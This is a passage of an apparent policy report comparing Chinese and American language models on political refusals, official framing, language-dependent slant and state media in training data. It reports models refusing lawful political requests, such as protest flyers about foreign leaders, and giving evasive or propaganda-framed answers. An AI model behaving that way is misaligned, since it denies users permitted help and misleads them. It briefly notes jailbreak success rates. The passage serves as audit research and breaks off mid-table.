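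Comparing models by country mixes these causes together, and there is no exempt group of otherwise similar Chinese companies to compare against. Auditing more American and Chinese models would therefore give a more precise estimate of the average gap in refusals but would not show what causes it.

The explanation from training text partly overlaps with the legal one. If a model's training text contains little about a protest because censors deleted posts about it in 2011, the state has still affected the model's answer, though through older laws and without instructing the developer. Repealing the 2023 rules would not restore the missing information.

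Comparing copies of one model on different services can help show whether its restrictions come from the model or the service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on DeepSeek's own service to 100 questions about China-sensitive topics differed consistently from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. If both copies had the same weights, the difference more likely came from DeepSeek's service than from the model. That would fit the legal explanation, but it would not show that DeepSeek added the restrictions because of the law.

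None of the audits compares one company's political refusals just before and after a rule change, so they provide no evidence like that from the withdrawn companion characters.

A government can predict some effects of a ban without knowing why refusal rates differ between countries. Replacing the tested Chinese models with the tested American ones would reduce refusals of lawful political requests, especially those about China. The cause matters more for predicting how long the difference will last, because a legally required filter is easier to remove than a restriction in a model's weights.

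## What models say when they do answer

A chatbot can answer a question and still keep to a government's account. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) asked three Chinese and two American chatbots why the Chinese Communist Party suppresses dissent. None of them refused, so a count of refusals would score all five the same, but their answers differed. DeepSeek replied that the party restricts dissent only when it threatens social stability or national security. Doubao treated the question as misinformation, and Baidu's Ernie denied that any suppression takes place. ChatGPT answered that suppression preserves the party's dominance, and Claude presented the party's reasons alongside criticism from abroad.

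Some audits deliberately exclude selectively framed answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* does so because they don't show up as refusals. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues argue that this misses much of Chinese policy, which distinguishes withholding information from "guidance", or shaping opinion through what people are told. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, programmers published altered copies that no longer refused questions but still gave guided answers.

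Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including products that other firms had built on Chinese models, and found some guidance in all of them. The guidance extended to religion, culture and China's reputation abroad. The study is qualitative, and a model fails its test by giving a single guided answer, so it cannot show how often users would encounter one.

### Four models, four kinds of answer

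In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) measured framing by having human reviewers code 128 Chinese-language replies from four small open-weight models. The questions covered eight subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and all had accusatory or provocative wording. A reply could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
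|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba (China) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek (China) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | Z.ai (China) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft (US) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

GLM would look like the most censored of the four models if judged only by refusals, but it was by far the most accurate. A ban on Chinese models would remove GLM along with Qwen and DeepSeek, and a user who switched from GLM to Phi would get fewer facts.

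The 128 replies appear to come from only 16 questions per model, each answered once normally and once after a control change to the model that made no difference, so Qwen's 94% represents about 15 questions out of 16. DeepSeek also made its model by retraining one of Alibaba's, so the similarity between the two may be partly inherited. A second reviewer agreed well with the first about official framing (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but much less about evasion (0.40), so Phi's 59% is the least certain of the main results.

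To check whether provocative questions alone make models answer defensively, Frank wrote matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. All nine models in a wider test answered them neutrally. But these questions were only in English, not Chinese, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the subject from that of the language.

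The wider test used Google's Gemini to score official framing from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). On the 16 Chinese questions, Qwen2.5 refused one and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3 refused four and averaged 4.83, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5.00. Yang and colleagues found a similar shift in Qwen's image-reading models. The fall in refusals here involves only four questions, and no human checked the scores of 5. Gemini also tends to label too many replies as political. In another sample, it labelled 43 replies as evasive in the party's favour, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14.

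A larger screen showed that a short list of questions can give misleading results. With eight sensitive questions about China and eight matching Western ones, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor the Chinese subjects more, by 88 percentage points. With 32 of each, the gap was 9 points. Baidu's Ernie moved from −50 points, meaning more apparent censorship of the Western subjects, to +74. Of the 38 models that returned usable data, 29 had a gap of 10 points or less in either direction, and only four exceeded 20 points: Ernie, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and Amazon's Nova.

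### Recognising a subject and responding to it

The paper's larger claim is that models from different companies represent the same subjects as sensitive but have learned to respond to them differently. A model turns each question into long lists of numbers, one at each layer. Frank trained a simple classifier to tell sensitive questions from ordinary ones using only these numbers, and it was right every time.

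The classifier's perfect sorting of the 48 questions shows nothing by itself, because with thousands of numbers for each question it could also perfectly sort them with random labels. In a harder test, the classifier was trained on five subjects and tested on an unseen sixth. At each model's best layer it was right 94–100% of the time, compared with about 50% for random labels. It did as well on Microsoft's Phi as on the Chinese models, so a general marker of political sensitivity is not itself a sign of censorship.

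The next experiment tried to remove the marker. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer and *v* is the direction (scaled to length one) that separates sensitive questions from ordinary ones, the altered list is

*h′* = *h* − α(*h·v*)*v*

where α sets the strength of the change. A model that has the facts but has learned to withhold them should then answer accurately.

The paper reports success in three of four models, but the improvement was small. Across GLM, DeepSeek and Phi together, accurate replies rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive replies that favoured the party fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and only 1% of its altered replies were accurate.

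Better evidence comes from GLM-Z1, another Z.ai model, which the researcher did not alter. In English, it gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Ignorance may explain some of the inaccurate answers that Pan and Xu recorded, but it cannot explain these refusals, because the model's weights contained the facts. Slanted answers in Chinese could come from the training text, but refusals more likely come from post-training, since sources such as newspapers don't contain chatbot refusals.

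### Caution about propaganda, or avoidance of true criticism

A model that won't write a political post may be guarding against propaganda or protecting a government from criticism. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can distinguish the two. Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts the claims, and an AI model rates how much harm each would do if it were false and widely believed. Each week the benchmark uses 50 of the claims rated more harmful, and its scores exclude any that a fact-checking model has labelled true. Some of the remaining claims are misleading or unverifiable rather than plainly false.

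Each of 17 models receives every claim in four prompts, ranging from a bare request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer. The prompts do not mention the claim's source. A model complies if its post repeats the claim or makes it worse. Another AI model judges compliance, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 92.3% of the time.

In two control tests, models were asked to write posts, one on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and one on 50 well-grounded claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. The last column of the table shows compliance on the uncontroversial facts minus compliance on the critical claims, calculated from unrounded figures.

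| Model | Developer's country | State campaign claims | Uncontroversial facts | China-critical claims | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 9% | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 13% | 70% | 83% | −14 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 25% | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 44% | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 62% | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | US | 63% | 98% | 90% | 8 |
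| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 66% | 91% | 86% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67% | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 76% | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 78% | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Ministral 14B | France | 91% | 96% | 98% | −3 |

A developer's country poorly predicts how its models respond to the campaign claims. The Chinese model Kimi complied less often than any tested OpenAI, Google or Meta model, while models from the French company Mistral complied most. Mistral's models also often made the claims more harmful. Ministral 8B, for example, added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful.

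A model's country of origin matters much more for true criticism of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 67% of the state campaigns' claims but only 18% of the documented facts about China, so general caution cannot explain the second figure. Kimi's rate was 64 points lower for China-critical facts than for uncontroversial ones, which makes its low score on campaign claims look less like a safety achievement. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. If Kimi had complied with all 55, its rate would have risen only to about 52%, still some 36 points below its rate for uncontroversial facts, so the filter accounts for less than half of the gap.

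GLM 5.2 is the exception among the Chinese models. Its 7-point drop is about the same as those of Gemini and Llama, and smaller than the OpenAI models' drops of 12 to 18 points. Gemma and the three Ministral models showed almost no drop. A small drop does not show that a model assesses political claims well, since the Ministral models wrote almost anything they were asked to. Haiku, by contrast, often added advice on journalistic ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening them.

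The benchmark includes no equally harsh but true claims about another country. A model that avoids accusing any government would also show a drop, though the small drops for Google, Meta and Mistral models suggest that such caution is uncommon. All the prompts were in English, so the test doesn't measure how models answer users who write in Chinese.

### Agreement with official narratives

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures Chinese official framing more directly. It asks models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position and records the average share of the party's talking points that the answers agree with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

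An earlier evaluation by the centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. But the rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives them as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2–3% for the American models. That test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a technology news site. CAISI later enlarged the question set, so the increase from 12% to 26% can't be read as a trend.

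The centre's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers only capabilities and cost, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't test whether the model repeats official narratives either. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has considered blacklisting Chinese AI companies, so results from researchers without that connection are a useful check.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study from the commercial evaluator Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages, and summed up the answer as "It's complicated." When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and listed the main documented areas. Ozerov scores a reply as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, presents the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with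 government authority. The first criterion could penalise a true answer, such as agreement with the Communist Party's claim that its rule has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

In three separate audits, GLM-4, GLM 5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash, all from the same Chinese company, answered accurately or critically about China. Not all of the company's models do this, since GLM-Z1 gave refusals in Chinese. Still, companies under the same Chinese rules differ in framing as well as in refusals.

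The results differ by language almost as clearly as by developer. Kimi agreed with the party nearly four times as often in Chinese as in English, and Yandex's Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda mostly in Russian. If the results for mainland Chinese carry over to the traditional characters used in Taiwan, a ban on Kimi would change the framing that people see in Taiwan more than the framing that English speakers see in Australia.

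### Ratings of public figures

Most of these tests check for one government's line. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tried to compare ideology more broadly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024). They prompted models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures in the six official UN languages, then had each model rate how favourably its description presented the person. Because the first prompt doesn't ask for an opinion, the method can detect a slant that direct questions would miss.

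Ratings differed between models from different regions, and the same model's ratings changed with the language used. American models differed from one another, especially over progressive values, and Chinese models split between those aimed at international users and those for the domestic market. The country average therefore does not show these differences, which a ban on one developer could widen or narrow.

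However, ratings of people are a narrow measure of values. A description of Deng Xiaoping could get the same favourable score for approving of his market reforms or for omitting his part in the 1989 crackdown. Ratings also don't show how a model would handle a user's own problem, such as a complaint against a local official.

### Dangerous requests, health and religion

Dangerous requests offer the best comparison outside politics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

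Part of this gap may come from the American companies' filters rather than the models themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American online service, but it is weaker evidence of what the developers trained their models to do.

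In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's training), compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. Yet in Liu and colleagues' test, the four Chinese models refused every harmful non-political request made without a jailbreak. The two results are compatible if developers in both countries treat much the same requests as harmful but differ in how well their models' refusals withstand jailbreaks.

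For health, sexuality and religion, there is too little evidence to show whether the developer's country matters. The closest study is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Every two weeks, the researchers ask models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics, using both English and Chinese for DeepSeek. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. DeepSeek often refused topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

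The most interesting result outside Chinese politics concerns an American model. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse requests for text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the drugs. The timing does not prove a connection, but it suggests that a model's norms on health can change even when its developer's country stays the same.

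The test compares only two companies, and repeating an encyclopedia article is very different from advising a patient. A model could repeat an article on contraception word for word and still give a worried teenager moralising advice. Some refusals also had little to do with the subject. In its first run, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals.

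## American models that repeat other countries' restrictions

A ban on DeepSeek keeps out one company's training choices and filters, but the Chinese state still influences American models, because American companies also train them on Chinese text and the state controls much of what Chinese media publish about politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) examines this influence in six studies. The first two look for state text in training data, the third retrains a model on such text, and the last three compare answers in different languages.

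### State text in the training data

The researchers compared two collections of Chinese news with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages. The first collection held 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions).

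About 3.1 million of the nearly 190 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed those sites from the training data would still keep most of the copied text.

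Counting state media by website therefore gives lower figures. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state outlets' own sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another open collection of web text. The share was much higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian. In both languages, about 60% of those pages came from outlets whose editors answer to a government, and the rest came from independent public media.

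The share of English state-media pages that came from such controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers starting to block the programs that collect training text. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, which makes the rise less alarming.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state text in the models' output. They chose 20-word phrases typical of the two news collections, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of Chinese web text in general, so the state text was probably in their training data. But a model that can complete a party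 slogan may still describe the party critically, so this test doesn't show that the text changed any answers.

### Retraining a model on scripted news

Only the third study changed a model's training text and measured the result. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

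- news that the government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates; and
- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state text found earlier.

Each version then went through the same English post-training. The researchers asked 144 questions about China and recorded how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the rate for questions in Chinese was almost 80%.

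The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the shift therefore came from Chinese text in general, and the comparison with matched news shows what the scripts added. The researchers asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 documents, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country and cited "people's democracy", a party concept.

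Training on simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Mainland state media could therefore affect the answers that people in Taiwan, who write in traditional Chinese, get from an American model.

This is the best causal evidence in the paper, but it comes from a small model released in 2023. The 80% figure is how often answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became. A commercial developer mixes state articles with much more text from other sources and may do far more post-training, and either could weaken the effect.

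### The same question in Chinese and in English

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

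An AI judge then compared answers from four models and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from the study. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define "democracy".

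The fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 questions that ChatGPT users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. The ChatGPT questions show that people do ask chatbots about these subjects, though the study doesn't estimate how often.

The researchers changed only the language of each question, so language caused the difference, but the role of state media is an inference. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China even when no official has scripted their words, and a model would learn from their writing too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which answers to questions about border disputes favoured India in Hindi and China in Chinese. A language can apparently tilt answers towards a country even without scripted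 news like China's.

State media can also influence chatbots' answers through web search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots, most of them American, and found that they repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard attributes this to the Mandarin sources the chatbots rely on. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, and the models' answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language articles written for foreigners, so people who ask in English can be affected too.

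### Press freedom and answers in 37 countries

The final study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Hungary, Thailand and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked the models roughly 134 questions about each country, in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' local-language answers about it tended to be compared with their English ones. For the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between languages, or the local-language ones were slightly less favourable.

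This result is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, in how much text their people put online, and in how dangerous it is to criticise the government. If people keep their complaints off the internet out of fear, a model could learn a flattering picture of the government without being trained on any state newspapers. The pattern still held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish instead of English for comparison, so it isn't specific to English.

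The four commercial models in the language comparisons (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models) were old by the time the paper appeared. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, repeats the final study with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finds the same relationship with press freedom. Unlike the paper, it leaves out questions that a model refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result is based on a more selective set of answers.

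A model with only a small gap between languages can still be slanted. According to *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, DeepSeek V4 Pro shows little difference because it is favourable in both languages. The page therefore scores every model in each language with a Bradley–Terry model, where the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge finds one answer more favourable than the other. English speakers who switch from DeepSeek to an American model could still get considerably different answers. Chinese speakers who switch would still get whatever slant the American model has in Chinese.

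### Language and other political subjects

Language also affects answers on subjects that have little to do with any one government. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten neutral ones on each topic in each language. Software then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

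Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell. The other 12% was systematic. Language explained 62% of that systematic part, and the choice of model explained 12%. Language therefore accounts for about 7% of the total variation and the model for a little over 1%, so a single answer is weak evidence of the effect of either.

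The choice of developer may still matter for questions about China, because the method compares a model's neutral passages with its own arguments for and against, and so can miss a slant that runs through all three. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that a language's lean varied by topic. Two languages far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or swap sides.

Some models are much more consistent across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote yes or no on Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while a Mistral model did so on only 50%. Models can evidently avoid large differences between languages, at least on questions that no government has flooded with scripted news.

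### Refusals to criticise foreign leaders

American models can also refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026 and published the results in July. The tests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia.

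The main result comes from two requests, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. Each request was made about four targets per place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. DeepSeek's models don't explain the gap, since the averages without them would be about 34% and 16%.

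| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused more than most. The overall averages imply that together they refused roughly 45% of the requests for permissive places and 66% for restrictive ones.

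Google's two models are subject to the same laws, but only Gemini 3 Pro refused. No foreign law forces an American developer to restrict its models this way, and Google evidently can offer a model without such restrictions.

The flyers about named leaders show the contrast most clearly, over five tries each.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 refused | Gemini 3 Pro refused | Llama 4 Maverick refused |
|---|---|---|---|
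| Xi Jinping, China | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
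| King Charles III, Britain | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Speech laws alone don't explain the refusal rate for Taiwan. People there can criticise their president freely, but across all the models the rate was the fifth highest of the ten countries, above that of one restrictive country. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject regardless of its speech laws.

### "Censorship-by-proxy"

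The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model extends one state's speech restrictions to people in other countries without telling them. The term covers both deliberate and unintended effects. In the Board's example, a group in Brisbane wants to protest against the Chinese or Saudi government but can't get a model's help with a flyer that would be legal in Australia.

The test didn't quite examine that case. The flyer request began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country concerned, and didn't mention Australia. A model could have been responding to the danger to a protester in Riyadh. The limerick is a better test of the Board's claim because it involves no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer. The American models' extra refusals in Liu and colleagues' petition test are ambiguous for the same reason, since the activity took place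 in China. Requesting a flyer for a march in Brisbane would settle whether the models were responding to that danger.

Other answers suggest that concern about danger plays some part. When the Board asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, the models advised against it more often for restrictive countries. Their written reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

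A model's stated reason for refusing isn't evidence of the cause, because the model has no access to a record of its training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it makes none about "any political figure, regardless of country", yet it made all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting a monarch, which sounds more plausible but is no better as evidence. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, writing as a member of the Board, accepts that the cause is unknown and suggests that careless development could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

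The Board calls its own test limited. It used only two wordings for the requests behind its main result, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that wording can matter more than anything else. It also picked the ten places by hand. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

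The developers have said almost nothing about either study. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. That test compares how a model treats requests from opposing sides of an issue, so a model could do well on it and still refuse to make flyers about Xi while making them about Trump. The Oversight Board can't compel any of the companies to act, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta funds the Board but had no role in the research.

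### What a ban can and cannot change

Banning DeepSeek could lead to more refusals but fewer answers that favour Beijing, depending on which model people use instead. If an Australian switched from DeepSeek-V3 to Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate for the Board's flyers and limericks about restrictive countries would rise from 35% to 59%. If they switched to Grok 4 Fast, it would fall to zero. When giving opinions about China, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about one of 31.

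One model can behave differently in different languages, so a calculation of exposure has to count each combination of model and language separately. A ban moves people's questions to another model but doesn't change the language they ask in. After a ban on DeepSeek, a family in Sydney that speaks Mandarin at home would probably keep asking in Chinese, and an American chatbot could give them more favourable answers about the Chinese government than it gives their English-speaking neighbours.

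Developers could reduce that difference. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told Tang that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources. A company could also have its chatbot translate each Chinese question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues warn that translation would remove only a visible symptom, because the state's text would still be in the training data.

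## Open weights: banned developers' models under other names

After a government blocks DeepSeek's app, other companies can still offer the same models without the filter DeepSeek applies in its own service. Restrictions learned in training stay in the weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that they can also pass to products made by retraining those weights.

A ban on an app can therefore leave people with a less restricted version of the same model. The size of the difference depends on how many of the chatbot's refusals came from the filter.

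### The same model through different services

*R1dacted* compares the Chinese company DeepSeek's service with its downloaded weights. The researchers collected 10,030 English questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that DeepSeek's R1 would not answer properly. They left out questions that any of three American models treated as unsafe. They put the questions to other models and looked for refusals and for template-like statements that favoured China without answering.

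| Model | Where it ran | Censored replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output | The researchers' own machines | 0.15–0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | The researchers' own machines | 0.13% |
| R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained by the American company Perplexity | Perplexity's service | 0% |

When the researchers ran QwQ themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, although the study gives no figure. R1 kept its restrictions outside DeepSeek's service, but its censorship rate on these questions is 100% because the researchers chose questions that it censored. The audit that found R1's answers on Amazon's cloud close to those of Western models used other questions, and the two hosts' settings may also have differed.

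In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) put simple questions about companies' annual reports to 20 models. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the identical requests were all answered when sent through an intermediary. The intermediary passed them on to Moonshot's servers, so this was not a test of a downloaded copy, but it does show that the refusals came from a filter and not from the weights.

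Eight of the 20 rejected questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political. Two were about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, which had mentioned protests in Hong Kong as a business risk. Refusals like these are rare. Apart from Kimi's 20, Spörer counted 18 in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, and none with models from elsewhere.

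### Companies that run the models themselves

A company can run open weights on its own servers or rent a copy from an American cloud provider. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that this lets firms adapt a model while keeping control of their data. It also addresses the main objection behind the Western bans on DeepSeek, because customers' prompts no longer have to go to China, but it doesn't change political answers that the model learned in training. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally in its tests, so the filter on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the Chinese Communist Party narratives CAISI found.

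Firms have reasons to use these models besides price. In Spörer's test, Kimi K2.6 answered 83.5% of the financial questions correctly, behind only two Claude models and slightly ahead of the human annotators at 82.8%. TechRepublic reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by more than 1,000% during 2025. But according to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period after its release, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

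Much office work may never trigger the restrictions trained into R1. *R1dacted* found no censorship when R1 summarised or translated 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, although R1 did restrict its answers to direct questions about the same subjects. A firm that uses R1 to summarise documents would therefore notice little, but a public chatbot built on R1 could give those restricted answers to people who have never heard of DeepSeek.

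### Answers about other countries

Someone who never asks about China can still get the Chinese government's views from a Chinese model. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a paper from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, tested this by asking four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from national cuisine to the treatment of political opposition. The models answered in April 2026, first in English and then in Mandarin. The requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that sends them to various companies hosting each model.

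Claude scored each answer from 0 (stayed on the subject) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric). A score of 2 or more counted as significant insertion. In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers about countries other than Taiwan, almost 10%, scored 2 or more. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia, then praised China's contribution to world peace under the Communist Party.

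The rates were much higher on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Significant insertion in English | Significant insertion in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
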